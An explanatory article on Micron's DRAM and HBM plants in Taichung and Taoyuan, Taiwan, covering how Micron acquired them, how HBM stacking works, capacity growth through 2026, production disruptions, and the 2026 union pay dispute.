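# Micron's memory chip plants in Taiwan: Taichung and Taoyuan

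## How Micron came to own two DRAM makers in Taiwan, 2003 to 2018

Micron Technology is an American maker of memory chips based in Boise, Idaho. Much of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, comes from two sites in Taiwan. Its subsidiary Micron Memory Taiwan runs the plant in Taichung, on the central west coast, and another subsidiary, Micron Technology Taiwan, runs the one in Taoyuan, just west of Taipei. Elpida of Japan and Powerchip of Taiwan started the Taichung plant as a joint venture called Rexchip Electronics. Infineon of Germany and Nanya of Taiwan started the Taoyuan plant as a joint venture called Inotera Memories. Micron bought its shares in the two companies between 2008 and 2016, usually when an earlier owner had run short of money.

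### What a DRAM plant does

DRAM stores each bit of data as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thinned DRAM chips, joined by vertical wires, that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data quickly. Each memory layer starts as a DRAM chip, so the capacity of a company's DRAM plants limits how much HBM it can make.

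A fab is a factory that makes chips in a cleanroom. The chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, each of which holds hundreds of chips. Both Taiwanese plants use wafers 300 mm across. The front end builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer over months. The back end thins and cuts the finished wafer, then stacks, packages and tests the chips. The two stages can happen at different sites. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that Inotera sent its first wafers to Nanya's and Infineon's assembly plants for packaging.

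Most of a fab's cost is its equipment. According to Micron's *Form 10-K* (2014), its annual report to American regulators, its plants generally run 24 hours a day, and it replaces a large part of its equipment every three to five years. Dust, minute impurities in materials or a faulty machine can force it to scrap wafers. A chipmaker still has to pay for its machines when a fab stands idle, and if it stops buying new ones, its chips soon cost more to make than its rivals'.

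### Technology in exchange for capacity

Both Taiwanese plants grew out of a type of deal common in the DRAM industry in the 2000s. A foreign firm supplied the process (the full sequence of steps and settings for making a given generation of chip), a Taiwanese partner put up money for a fab, and the two split the wafers. The foreign firm increased its output without building a whole plant, and its partner gained a process it could not have developed alone.

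In practice the foreign side often paid something too. Infineon (2002) announced that it and Nanya would each put €550 million into their venture by 2005. The planned investment was about €2.2 billion, so the rest would presumably come from lenders and later shareholders. Elpida later came closer to the pure form of the bargain. It was already buying half of what Powerchip made at its older fabs in Hsinchu, and it then negotiated to take all of Powerchip's memory for personal computers. TechPowerUp reported the companies' claim that this would let Elpida expand its capacity without any capital spending.

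The arrangement's weakness was that the fab needed continual investment. One maker's standard DRAM works much like another's, so makers compete largely on price. When prices fall, a maker protects its margin by moving to a newer process that fits more memory on each wafer, which requires new machines. A Taiwanese partner had to help pay for those machines from sales of its share of the output, which was then selling for less.

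New capacity was also getting more expensive. Inotera's 2002 plan worked out to roughly $44,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, at that year's exchange rate of about a dollar to the euro. In 2006, according to IT World Canada, Elpida and Powerchip planned to spend $13.9 billion on fabs for 240,000 wafers a month, or about $58,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. That suggests a rise of nearly a third in four years, though the comparison is rough because the two budgets may not cover the same items.

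*Micron Technology Announced 100% Acquisition of Inotera Memories* (Liu, 2015) puts Nanya's losses at NT$59.9 billion ($1.81 billion) over the six years from 2007. In fiscal 2012, the companies Micron partly owned, of which Inotera was the largest, had a combined operating loss of $751 million on sales of $1.8 billion. The firms that supplied the technology went bankrupt, first Qimonda, which had taken over Infineon's DRAM business in 2006, in 2009, and then Elpida in 2012. The plants needed an owner that could supply a manufacturing process and pay for the upgrades.

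### Inotera, the Taoyuan plant

Infineon and Nanya signed the final contracts for Inotera in November 2002, and construction of the fab began before the end of the year. The cleanroom was ready at the end of 2003, and the first wafers entered production in early 2004. Shilov (2016), in *Micron Completes Acquisition of Inotera Memories*, dates the company to early 2003 and says Nanya owned two-thirds of it. The founders' announcement describes a 50:50 venture, which is better evidence for the original split. The founders planned for about 50,000 wafers a month. By 2008, Inotera had two fabs and made 120,000 a month.

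That autumn, Micron paid $400 million for Qimonda's stake of about 35.5 percent in Inotera, and arranged $285 million in loans for the purchase. The terms, set out in EDACafe's *Micron Technology Strengthens Its Partnership With Nanya Technology Corporation*, gave Micron half of Inotera's capacity and left the other half to Nanya. Micron also brought a different kind of memory cell. Its process built the capacitor that holds each bit's charge above the silicon surface, whereas Infineon's etched it into the silicon as a deep trench.

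In January 2011 Michael Jaffé, the administrator of Qimonda's insolvency, asked a Munich court to undo the sale of Qimonda's Inotera shares to Micron. In March 2014 the court ruled in an interim judgment that Micron should hand back the shares it still held from the deal. By that August those shares had a market value of $2.06 billion, about five times what Micron had paid. The judgment did not take effect immediately, and Micron appealed. The appeal was still pending in the autumn of 2017, according to Micron's *Form 10-K* (2017).

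Until December 2012, Micron bought half of Inotera's wafers at a price set by a formula that shared the profit margin among Micron, Nanya and Inotera. From January 2013, it bought nearly all of Inotera's DRAM at a discount to market prices. Its purchases rose from $646 million in fiscal 2012 to $2.68 billion in fiscal 2014.

Part of that increase came from rising DRAM prices. Micron bought Inotera's chips at a discount to the market price, so what it paid rose with the market, and in fiscal 2014 it paid significantly more for them than it cost to make similar chips in its own fabs. It got some of the money back as a shareholder, as its share of Inotera's profit that year was $465 million, but by then it held only a third of the shares. Shilov explained that if Micron owned the rest, it would get the chips at production cost and could decide for itself when to upgrade the fab.

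In December 2015 Micron offered NT$30 a share for the 67 percent of Inotera it did not own, about 30 percent above the market price of roughly NT$23. Nanya and its affiliates had bought new Inotera shares at NT$9.47 in Micron's fiscal 2013, and the market price had reached NT$51.90 by August 2014. According to the Taipei Times (2016), the two sides had meant to close the deal in July 2016, but Micron postponed the closing in June, and speculation that the deal would collapse continued until October, when Inotera's board approved a December closing.

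The deal closed on 6 December 2016. Micron (2016) valued it at about $4.0 billion, net of Inotera's cash and debt. Nanya received NT$47.6 billion for its Inotera shares and used part of the money to buy $995 million of Micron stock. It also received options to license Micron's next two DRAM processes, subject to limits on volume, so it stayed in the business as a small independent maker.

By this time, Inotera's plant reportedly made 35 percent of Micron's total output, according to Shilov. Shilov gave no basis for the figure, which could refer to wafers or bits, and to DRAM alone or all of Micron's memory, so it is best read as a sign of scale. The market researcher TrendForce found that the plant had moved to Micron's 20-nanometre process faster than Micron's own fabs had. Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, joined the closing ceremony in Taoyuan. In a statement carried by NikKTech, Micron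 said it was now the island's largest foreign employer and investor, and described its work in Taiwan up to then as wafer manufacturing, the front end of chipmaking.

### Rexchip, the Taichung plant

When Elpida and Powerchip set up Rexchip in November 2006, they planned four fabs in the Central Taiwan Science Park, each making 60,000 wafers a month. Powerchip had already started building the first. The partners expected the site to become the largest concentration of 300 mm DRAM fabs in the world, according to TechPowerUp's *Elpida and Powerchip Sign Agreement to Establish DRAM Joint Venture in Taiwan* (2006).

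In December 2008 Powerchip agreed to sell its partner Elpida 94 million Rexchip shares for NT$1.2 billion ($39 million). *Elpida Memory Raises Ownership in Rexchip Electronics* (Liu, 2008) reported that the sale would raise Elpida's stake from 48.8 to 52 percent, that the partners would split the wafers in the same proportion, and that Elpida would gain an extra board seat. By 2012 Elpida held about 65 percent.

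On 27 February 2012 Elpida asked the Tokyo District Court for protection from its creditors. That July Micron agreed to rescue it for 200 billion yen, then about $2.5 billion. Micron would pay 60 billion yen of this in cash for Elpida's shares. Elpida, by then a Micron subsidiary, would pay its creditors the other 140 billion in yearly instalments through 2019, using what Micron paid it to make chips. In a separate deal Micron agreed to pay Powerchip and its affiliates about NT$10 billion, or $334 million, for their 24 percent stake in Rexchip. TechPowerUp reported the terms of both deals.

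Both deals closed on 31 July 2013, giving Micron control of about 89 percent of Rexchip and all of its output. Micron recorded a price of $949 million for Elpida and the Rexchip shares, against net assets of $2.6 billion, and booked most of the difference as a gain. The low price reflected how little a DRAM maker could sell for at the end of a long slump. Micron also took on the debt to Elpida's creditors, which is already subtracted in the net assets figure.

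Micron acquired much less capacity in Taichung than the partners had planned in 2006. Micron (2013) listed a single Rexchip fab there. That fab and Elpida's fab in Hiroshima could together produce a little over 185,000 wafers a month, whereas the partners had planned to make 240,000 in Taichung alone. The two fabs still raised Micron's manufacturing capacity by about 45 percent.

Micron bought out nearly all of the remaining shareholders over the next year for $146 million. By 28 August 2014, outsiders held less than 1 percent of the company, by then renamed Micron Memory Taiwan. Micron therefore effectively owned the Taichung plant outright more than two years before it owned the one in Taoyuan. In January 2026, Micron returned to the Powerchip group with a letter of intent to buy another fab, at Tongluo, for $1.8 billion, Bloomberg Government reported in *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication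 Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026).

### The UMC and Fujian Jinhua case

DRAM secrets from Micron's Taichung company also ended up at a competitor. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, had no DRAM business when it hired Stephen Chen, a former president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Chen negotiated a deal to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, and hired two more people from Micron, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential files with them. UMC admitted all this when it pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in an American federal court in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. It paid a $60 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the charges of conspiracy and economic espionage against it. Meanwhile, Taiwan prosecuted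 UMC, Ho, Wang and a UMC executive, Rong Le-tien. In June 2020 the Taichung District Court fined UMC NT$100 million and sentenced the three men to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Engineers Found Guilty of Stealing Micron Secrets for China* (2020). UMC and Micron settled in November 2021. Two months later Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court overturned the first judgment, acquitted Rong, and reduced the sentences to a year for Ho and six months for Wang, both with probation. It ordered UMC to pay NT$20 million, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). Fujian Jinhua contested the American charges, and in February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found it not guilty after a trial without a jury in San Francisco. Prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated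 Micron's data, the South China Morning Post reported.

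## How HBM came to Taichung and how capacity grew, 2018 to 2026

At the end of 2016, Micron's two Taiwanese plants made wafers, and packaging happened elsewhere. Over the next ten years, Micron added packaging and test buildings in Taichung, and the packaging buildings brought HBM to Taiwan. Micron also added a new fab beside them and a second campus at Tongluo, about 15 miles away.

### A back end beside the fab

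Micron bought its first back-end site in Taiwan at auction. In March 2017 it paid $89.2 million for the assets of Cando Corporation, whose cleanroom was next to the Taichung fab. Micron (2017) planned to start production there that August and expected the site's closeness to the fab to shorten the time from wafer to finished chip.

Micron formally opened the plant on 26 October 2018. By then the science park's administration put Micron's planned investment in it at about NT$50 billion ($1.61 billion), according to the Taipei Times. That was about 18 times the auction price. About 1,500 of Micron's at least 7,000 employees in Taiwan worked there. Taiwan Today's *Micron inaugurates back-end DRAM facility in Taichung* (2018) described it as the only place in Micron's network that could take DRAM through the whole process. Micron planned to do all its product testing there, according to NOWnews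 (2018).

The plant became an HBM plant some time after it opened. Its first products included stacked chips and "high-bandwidth mobile DRAM", which despite its name is memory for expensive smartphones, not HBM.

On 6 November 2023, Micron opened a building in Taichung to probe, package and test chips, including HBM3E, the generation of HBM it was then preparing to sell. Micron's *台灣美光歡慶台中四廠正式落成啟用* (2023) calls the building Taichung's fourth fab. Its English name is Advanced Assembly and Test Taiwan (AATT). It has five levels, according to Han and Shen's *Micron expands advanced assembly and test facility in central Taiwan*. 台灣大紀元's *美光深化台灣布局 賴清德：台灣半導體如虎添翼* (2026) reported that a second building, AATT2, opened in Taichung on 15 October 2026, also as part of Micron's HBM expansion.

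### How DRAM wafers become an HBM stack

Details differ between manufacturers, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The fab builds memory circuits on a DRAM wafer and leaves space on each chip for vertical connections. A separate wafer holds the base dies. A base die sits at the bottom of each stack and passes data between the memory and the processor.
2. Etching machines cut thousands of narrow holes into the silicon of each chip. The fab lines the holes with an insulator and fills them with copper, which makes the through-silicon vias (TSVs). This normally comes after the transistors and before the upper layers of wiring.
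3. Fine needles touch each chip on the finished wafer and test it. Chipmakers call this step probe. It shows which chips are good enough to stack.
4. A machine fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds its back until only a few tens of micrometres of silicon remain, less than the width of most human hairs. The lower ends of the copper vias now reach the surface. The plant also forms tiny metal bumps that will connect each layer to the next.
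5. The plant cuts up the wafer, picks out the good chips and stacks them on a base die. Heat and pressure join the bumps, and resin fills the gaps between layers.
6. The plant moulds more resin around the stacks, cuts them apart and tests each one at high speed and temperature.
7. The finished stack goes to a company such as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors. TSMC mounts several stacks beside a processor in one package, with short, dense wiring between them.

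Small defects become expensive in step 5. Suppose, as an illustration, that each layer joins the stack correctly 99 percent of the time and that one bad layer ruins the whole stack. About 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would then survive (0.99¹²), compared with 92 percent of 8-layer stacks and 85 percent of 16-layer stacks. If the plant built a hundred 12-layer stacks, about 12 of the 1,200 layers would fail, but it would have to throw away about 11 stacks, or some 136 chips, nearly all of them good. Real stacks have spare connections that rescue some of these failures, and Micron does not publish its actual yields.

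Losses like these are one reason Micron gets fewer gigabytes from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of DDR5, the memory in ordinary servers and PCs. Another is that the TSVs take up room on each chip. According to Tom's Hardware, Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron told the Hot Chips conference in 2026 that the gap is growing with every generation.

### Which steps happen in Taiwan

There is good evidence that Micron stacks its HBM in Taiwan. In September 2023 Lu Donghui, head of Micron's Taiwanese business, said Taiwan was the only place where Micron had advanced packaging, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Micron Focuses on HBM Advanced Process and Packaging* (2023). The finished stacks then went to the customer's chosen chipmaker, such as TSMC, Intel or Samsung, or to an independent packaging firm.

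It is less clear where the wafers come from. TrendForce, citing the head of Micron Taiwan, reported that Micron made the memory chips for HBM3E in both Taiwan and Japan. In an announcement that November, Micron also referred to expanding HBM3E capacity in both countries. Fortune (2025) instead described a split in which the United States handled design, Japan made the memory and Taiwan packaged and tested it. But Fortune's article also wrongly described the memory in Nvidia's RTX 50 graphics cards as HBM, when it is a different type called GDDR7. So Taiwan probably makes some of the wafers, though Japan may still have made most of them in early 2025. Micron does not publish the split.

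Even within Taiwan, it is hard to assign a chip to one plant. 3DTested's *Inside Micron's most advanced memory fab*, an account of a visit in early 2024, reports that Micron runs the Taichung and Taoyuan fabs as a single operation, which it calls "One Mega Taiwan". It also lists separate buildings in Taichung for probe, for ordinary assembly and test, and for advanced assembly.

Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), the Powerchip group's contract chipmaker, is taking on back-end wafer work for Micron's HBM at its site in Hsinchu, according to 東森美洲電視's *美光在台投資破1.6兆 四大基地同步擴產攻HBM* (2026). Since this work is done on whole wafers, it most likely means steps such as thinning and forming bumps. Micron moved the first machine into an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in November 2026 and expects the plant's first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入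 2027年初首批產出* (2026). Until then, Taiwan appears to be the only place where Micron stacks HBM.

### From HBM3E to HBM4

Micron expected to begin volume production of HBM3E in Taiwan in the first quarter of 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Micron to kick off HBM3E memory production in Taiwan in 1Q24*. The first version had eight layers and held 24 gigabytes. Nvidia chose it for its H200 AI accelerator. A 12-layer version made up most of Micron's HBM shipments by the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Micron's annual report for that year. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, examined Micron's HBM3E from a newer Nvidia system in *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*.

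In March 2026 Micron announced that it was making the next generation, HBM4, in high volume for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (release cited in Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*). The HBM4 stack has 12 layers, holds 36 gigabytes and moves more than 2.8 terabytes a second. Micron was also sending customers samples of a 16-layer version.

The 24-gigabyte and 36-gigabyte stacks both hold 3 gigabytes per layer, so the extra capacity comes from having more layers. At the same density, 16 layers would hold 48 gigabytes.

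HBM4 has about 2.3 times the bandwidth of HBM3E, mostly because it has twice as many data connections; each connection is only about a fifth faster. Micron's HBM3E has 1,024 connections that ran at about 9.2 gigabits a second each, or roughly 1.2 terabytes a second for the stack. With 2,048 connections, HBM4 needs only about 11 gigabits a second on each to reach 2.8 terabytes a second.

The base die is also changing. TSMC is to make custom base dies for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, according to a Borecraft blog post. The post was drafted with AI help, so it is weak evidence, but if it is right, some of Micron's stacks will depend on TSMC for both the base die and the final packaging.

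### More memory from each wafer

For most of this period, Micron increased its output in Taiwan mainly by moving to newer generations of its manufacturing process, called nodes. In 2018 Manish Bhatia, its head of global operations, expected the world's DRAM supply to grow by about 20 percent the next year. Micron planned to match that growth while keeping its wafer capacity constant.

At the end of 2018 both plants used the 1X node. Taoyuan was due to move to 1Y in 2019, while Taichung was due to introduce 1Z and bring it to mass production in 2020. Mass production of 1-alpha began in Taiwan in 2021. Micron developed 1-beta in Japan but began mass production in Taiwan in 2023, according to 3DTested. Micron claimed about 40 percent higher density for 1-alpha than for 1Z, TechPowerUp reported, and more than 35 percent higher for 1-beta than for 1-alpha. Together, these gains would let the same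 number of wafers hold about 1.9 times as much memory. Actual output would have risen less, since a new node starts with more faulty chips and Micron converts its lines gradually.

The next node, 1-gamma, is Micron's first to use extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. Micron planned early on to put an EUV machine in one of its Taichung fabs. By 2024 it planned to ramp up 1-gamma in Taiwan first and then in Japan. It began shipping 1-gamma chips in fiscal 2025, and Taichung is the most likely source of the first ones. Most of its DRAM bits that year still came from 1-beta.

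These conversions needed more space because newer nodes take more steps and more machines. In August 2019, TPCA Show's *美光在台擴廠 加碼4,000億* (2019) reported a NT$400 billion plan for two more fabs in Taichung, A3 and A5. A3 was to be complete in August 2020. A5, designed for 60,000 wafers a month, would follow if demand justified it. Micron confirmed only A3, which it said would mainly provide extra cleanroom space for upgrading its existing lines, and declined to discuss A5. 3DTested dates A3 to 2021 and does not list A5 among the production buildings in early 2024.

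3DTested and TechPowerUp both count three fabs in Taichung, which 3DTested lists as A1, A2 and A3. But TPCA Show reported that Micron had named the old Rexchip plant A1 and the Taoyuan plant A2. If the visitors' account mixed up the two sites, Taichung had only two production fabs. Anyone adding up capacity from these lists could count Taoyuan twice.

### What is known about capacity

There is no reliable current figure for how many wafers each site makes. Micron does not publish one, and the available figures are old or unofficial. The figure of 120,000 wafers a month for Inotera in Taoyuan dates from 2008. The figure of 60,000 for A5 was a design target that unnamed sources gave for a fab Micron would not confirm.

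In 2018, Bhatia called Taiwan Micron's largest DRAM manufacturing hub. Taiwan's share of output can't be worked out from that description or from Micron's accounts, which break down sales by product and type of customer. DRAM revenue rose from $17.60 billion in fiscal 2024 to $28.58 billion in fiscal 2025. Revenue at the business unit that sells HBM grew faster, from $3.79 billion to $13.52 billion, but the unit also sells other kinds of DRAM to large cloud companies, so its revenue is only an upper limit on HBM sales.

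### Tongluo

In 2026 Micron bought a building that already had a cleanroom. It seems to have been in a hurry because customers wanted more memory than its fabs could make. In the quarter that ended on 26 February 2026, revenue was $23.9 billion, nearly three times what it was a year earlier, while the cost of goods sold rose by only about 20 percent, according to Micron's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Most of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices, as you would expect in a shortage.

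On 17 January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to buy PSMC's P5 fab at Tongluo, in Miaoli County, for $1.8 billion in cash. It expected to complete the deal in the second quarter but closed it on 15 March. The site has about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom for 300 mm wafers, so Micron paid roughly $6,000 per square foot, excluding the cost of its own DRAM equipment.

The deal covered more than the building. Under the terms described in Micron's *美光簽署意向書收購銅鑼廠區，並與力積電展開策略合作關係* (2026), PSMC would move its operations out of Tongluo over an agreed period and do processing work on Micron's finished DRAM wafers, and Micron would help PSMC improve its own line of specialised DRAM. This looks a lot like the deals of the 2000s, except that Micron owns the fab.

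Tongluo adds nothing to memory supply in 2026. In January Micron expected it to contribute noticeably to DRAM wafer output from the second half of 2027. In March Micron (2026) said meaningful product shipments would start in fiscal 2028, which begins around the start of September 2027. The two dates are consistent, since a wafer must go through packaging and testing before Micron can sell the chips. Han and Wang reported the same target for DRAM and HBM in *Micron inaugurates Tongluo site, targets fiscal 2028 DRAM, HBM output*, when Micron inaugurated the site on 26 March.

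Micron also planned a second building at Tongluo with about 270,000 square feet of cleanroom, which would bring the site's total to about 570,000. It meant to start construction by 3 September 2026, the end of its fiscal year. Micron describes the site as an extension of the Taichung campus, so it can presumably package Tongluo's wafers on the lines in Taichung.

### The AUO plants and the total investment

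Micron had already bought factory space from another Taiwanese company, the display panel maker AUO. In 2024 it agreed to take over two AUO plants, which measure 146,033 and 32,500 square metres, according to TechPowerUp. Together they cover about 1.9 million square feet, far more than Tongluo, but these figures are for whole plants, not cleanrooms. AUO was to lease one of them back and continue making colour filters for screens.

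Micron said it would use at least some of the space to test wafers from Taichung and Taoyuan. Market sources expected the focus to be HBM. This is plausible, because a manufacturer that stacks 12 chips has good reason to find defective ones before stacking them. TrendForce's *Micron Plans 2nd Tongluo Facility After PSMC P5 Acquisition* (2026) noted that Micron now has a testing site in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. The site is probably part of the AUO purchase.

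Micron's total investment in Taiwan had passed NT$1.6 trillion, or about $50 billion, by 1 October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Micron's Taiwan investment exceeds NT$1.6 trillion* (2026). Lu Donghui, who gave the figure, said Micron had invested about half of it in the previous four years. That is about NT$200 billion a year, so every two years Micron was spending as much as the entire planned investment in A3 and A5.

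In January, President Lai Ching-te had put the total at more than NT$1.2 trillion, Taiwan News reported. The difference between the two figures does not reliably show how much Micron spent in those nine months, because both are minimums and the earlier one may have been out of date. The total is also a poor guide to capacity, because some of the money bought machines that Micron has since retired.

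In early October, 東森美洲電視 reported that Taichung, Tongluo, Tainan and Taoyuan were all expanding. By mid-October, Micron had halted construction of a new cleanroom at Fab 11E in Taoyuan during a dispute with the local union but kept its plans for EUV, according to *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute* (Han, 2026).

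## What has interrupted the plants, 2017 to December 2026

Between 2017 and 2024 a gas fault, a power cut and two earthquakes interrupted Micron's plants in Taiwan. The power cut lasted about an hour, but a fab can lose days or weeks of output to a stoppage that short. In 2026 a pay dispute led to a one-day strike in Taoyuan, and building work on a new cleanroom there stopped.

### Why a short stoppage costs so much

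A DRAM wafer spends roughly three months in the fab and goes through hundreds of steps, so the fab always holds about three months' worth of unfinished wafers. If the power or a gas supply fails, staff have to scrap some of them. Wafers inside a furnace or an etching machine are most at risk, because a step that stops halfway usually can't resume. Others spoil while waiting for the next step, because some surfaces oxidise if it comes too late.

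Suppose a fab starts 60,000 wafers a month and has 180,000 in process. If an hour without power ruins a tenth of them, the fab loses 18,000 wafers, or nine days of production.

Restarting also takes time. Cleanroom fans filter the air and keep the room at a higher pressure than its surroundings, so dust can get in when they stop. Staff have to clean the air and flush the gas pipes. Engineers then pump down the vacuum chambers and realign the lithography machines, which must place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below. They run test wafers through each machine before using it for wafers for sale. An earthquake can also knock machines out of alignment and break the quartz parts inside furnaces.

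Customers may not notice the missing chips for months, because a wafer lost early in production would have spent many more weeks in the fab and then in packaging. Stocks of finished chips can also cover a small gap. Prices can move much sooner, because buyers and sellers react to the news.

Micron's plants also depend on one another. The *FY25 climate-related financial risk report* warns that a disruption at one site "may have a disproportionate impact" on Micron's ability to make many products. For example, Micron stacks its HBM in Taichung, so a stoppage in the packaging buildings there could hold up memory wafers from Japan as well as Taiwan.

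### The nitrogen fault of 2017

Micron stopped Fab 2, one of the two fabs in Taoyuan, on 1 July 2017, seven months after it took full ownership of Inotera. A fault in the nitrogen supply had contaminated wafers and equipment, according to *Suspension of Inotera's Fab Disrupts DRAM Market* (2017) by DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research arm. DRAMeXchange estimated the loss at about 60,000 wafers a month, nearly half of Taoyuan's 125,000. It said this was 5.5 percent of the world's DRAM capacity for July, but its own figures give 5.3 percent.

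Micron denied reports of a nitrogen leak and an evacuation, but acknowledged a "minor facility event". Both accounts can be true, because a supply system can malfunction without leaking into the building. The fab was running again by 12 July, according to bit-tech's *Micron's Fab 2 facility reopens for business* (2017), although some reports had predicted a three-month stoppage.

The fab restarted quickly, so it probably lost well under 60,000 wafers. Even if it started no wafers for 11 days, it would have missed about 21,000 wafer starts, or 1.9 percent of the world's monthly capacity. Any scrapped wafers would add to that loss.

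Micron expected "no material impact" on its business, but a loss too small to matter to its accounts can still matter in a tight market. bit-tech therefore went too far in concluding that there would be no loss of world supply and no price rise. On 4 July the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, was up 3.15 percent for one common DRAM chip and 2.65 percent for another, according to eTeknix's *Are DRAM Prices Set to Rise Further After Micron Fab Issues?* (2017). Avril Wu of DRAMeXchange later said, in a note that TechPowerUp carried, that the stoppage had made tight supply worse in the second half of the year. Prices were already rising before the fault, so it can explain only part of the increase.

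### The power cut and earthquake of December 2020

On 3 December 2020 the Taoyuan plant lost power for about an hour. A magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck off Taiwan's north-east coast a week later, while the plant was still recovering. Micron told investors in January 2021 that the two events had affected its DRAM production and would reduce supply in the short term.

TrendForce estimated that the plant had 8.8 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. That figure is the plant's full capacity, not the output it lost. Spot prices rose over the following weeks, but demand for memory was recovering at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the interruption at Taoyuan caused.

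### The Hualien earthquake of April 2024

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck near Hualien on the east coast and affected Micron's plants on the other side of the island. Eight days later, Micron told investors it had not yet resumed full DRAM production. It expected to lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of its DRAM supply for the quarter, but found no permanent damage to its buildings or machines.

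Five percent of a quarter's output is four to five days of production at all of Micron's DRAM plants, including those outside Taiwan. TrendForce estimated the industry-wide loss at about 1 percent of the quarter's output. The two estimates are consistent, because Micron had roughly a fifth of the world DRAM market.

The effect on prices looks much larger. Several DRAM makers stopped quoting prices while they checked for damage. TrendForce had expected contract prices, which large buyers negotiate in advance, to rise 3 to 8 percent that quarter, and later raised its forecast to 13 to 18 percent. A 1 percent loss of supply probably didn't cause this increase alone. Makers were also moving capacity to HBM, and the earthquake seems to have made buyers more willing to accept increases the makers already wanted.

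| Event | Site | Length | Micron's estimate | Analysts' estimate | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fault, 1 July 2017 | Taoyuan, Fab 2 | Running again by 12 July | No material impact | DRAMeXchange: 60,000 wafers a month, 5.5% of world capacity for July | Spot prices up about 3% by 4 July |
| Power cut, 3 December 2020, and earthquake, 10 December | Taoyuan | About an hour without power, longer to recover | Lower DRAM supply in the short term | TrendForce: plant held 8.8% of world capacity; actual loss smaller | Spot prices rose over the following weeks |
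| Hualien earthquake, 3 April 2024 | Micron's Taiwanese plants | Not at full output on 11 April | Up to a mid-single-digit percentage of the quarter's DRAM supply | TrendForce: about 1% of world output for the quarter | Forecast rise in contract prices went from 3–8% to 13–18% |

There is no good evidence that an earthquake, power cut, drought or fuel shortage in 2025 or 2026 cost Micron a measurable amount of output in Taiwan. In its fiscal 2025 report, Micron said that climate-related problems had so far had only limited material effects on its finances. That statement covers storms and water shortages but not earthquakes or faulty equipment, which caused the stoppages in the table.

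### The pay dispute of 2026

The labour dispute grew out of Micron's record profits. Micron's separate unions in Taichung and Taoyuan together represent about 12,000 of its 15,000 employees in Taiwan. Both asked for a one-time bonus of 83 months' salary and for 15 percent of operating profit to go to workers' bonuses every quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026), which cited the news agency AFP.

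If the unions meant Micron's worldwide operating profit, the 15 percent would have come to at least $12.7 billion. That is about $210,000 for each of Micron's roughly 60,000 employees, or about $850,000 each if shared only among those in Taiwan. These figures are based on Micron's fiscal 2026 net income, which was $84.97 billion according to AiSeek's *Micron's Taoyuan workers authorize strike by 1,994 to 14 over bonus demands* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Operating profit is normally higher because it is counted before tax.

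The unions had a precedent for a fixed share. Samsung had averted a strike in South Korea by agreeing to tie its chip workers' bonuses to 10.5 percent of operating profit.

In September Micron announced a cash bonus of NT$1 million, about $31,000, for employees in Taiwan. The Taoyuan union objected because it wanted permanent profit sharing, not a single payment, and because Micron had announced the bonus during mediation without the union's agreement. The mediation failed that month. AsiaOne's *Micron's Taoyuan union in Taiwan secures authorisation to strike* (2026) reported that 1,994 members, 99 percent of those who took part, voted in early October to authorise a strike. AiSeek, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported 2,012 ballots, with 14 against. The union considered a "surprise strike", according to Focus Taiwan's *Micron Taoyuan union secures strike authorization, weighs 'surprise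 strike'* (2026).

Reuters' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026) reported that the Taoyuan union had announced a strike for 22 October, the day Micron was due to meet the Taichung union for mediation. But the Taichung union signed an agreement with Micron on 21 October and the two sides cancelled their mediation, according to Han's *Micron's Taichung union deal eases Taiwan DRAM strike risk* (2026).

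The Taoyuan union went ahead alone. AiSeek reported that Nikkei Asia had described the walkout as the first strike in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The strike probably had little effect on Micron's supply. Power and gas stay on during a strike, so most wafers can wait safely for a day. Even if the whole plant had stopped for a day, at its 2017 capacity it would have started only about 4,000 fewer wafers.

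### The Taichung agreement and its critics

Nine officials of the Taichung union signed the October agreement without consulting ordinary members, according to 三立新聞網's *美光勞資爭議／抗議升級！美光工會12/7無限期絕食* (2026). More than 10,000 members could not read the agreement. On 17 November some members protested outside the offices of Taiwan's cabinet, calling it a secret deal they had been forced to accept. Labour minister Hung Sun-han defended the agreement as lawful and said members who disputed it could go to court, according to a headline carried in 詹's *美光勞資爭議3度協調 工會修正10點內容* (2026).

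Opponents in Taichung turned to the Taoyuan union for help, and together they applied on 27 October to form a new union covering both sites. By mid-November 7,535 people had asked to join, about half of Micron's workforce in Taiwan. The new union could matter more to HBM supply than the Taoyuan union does, because it would have members in Taichung. Its organisers say their first aim is to give all employees a voice in negotiations, and that they are not forming it to strike. It is unclear whether members in Taichung could strike while the October agreement is in force.

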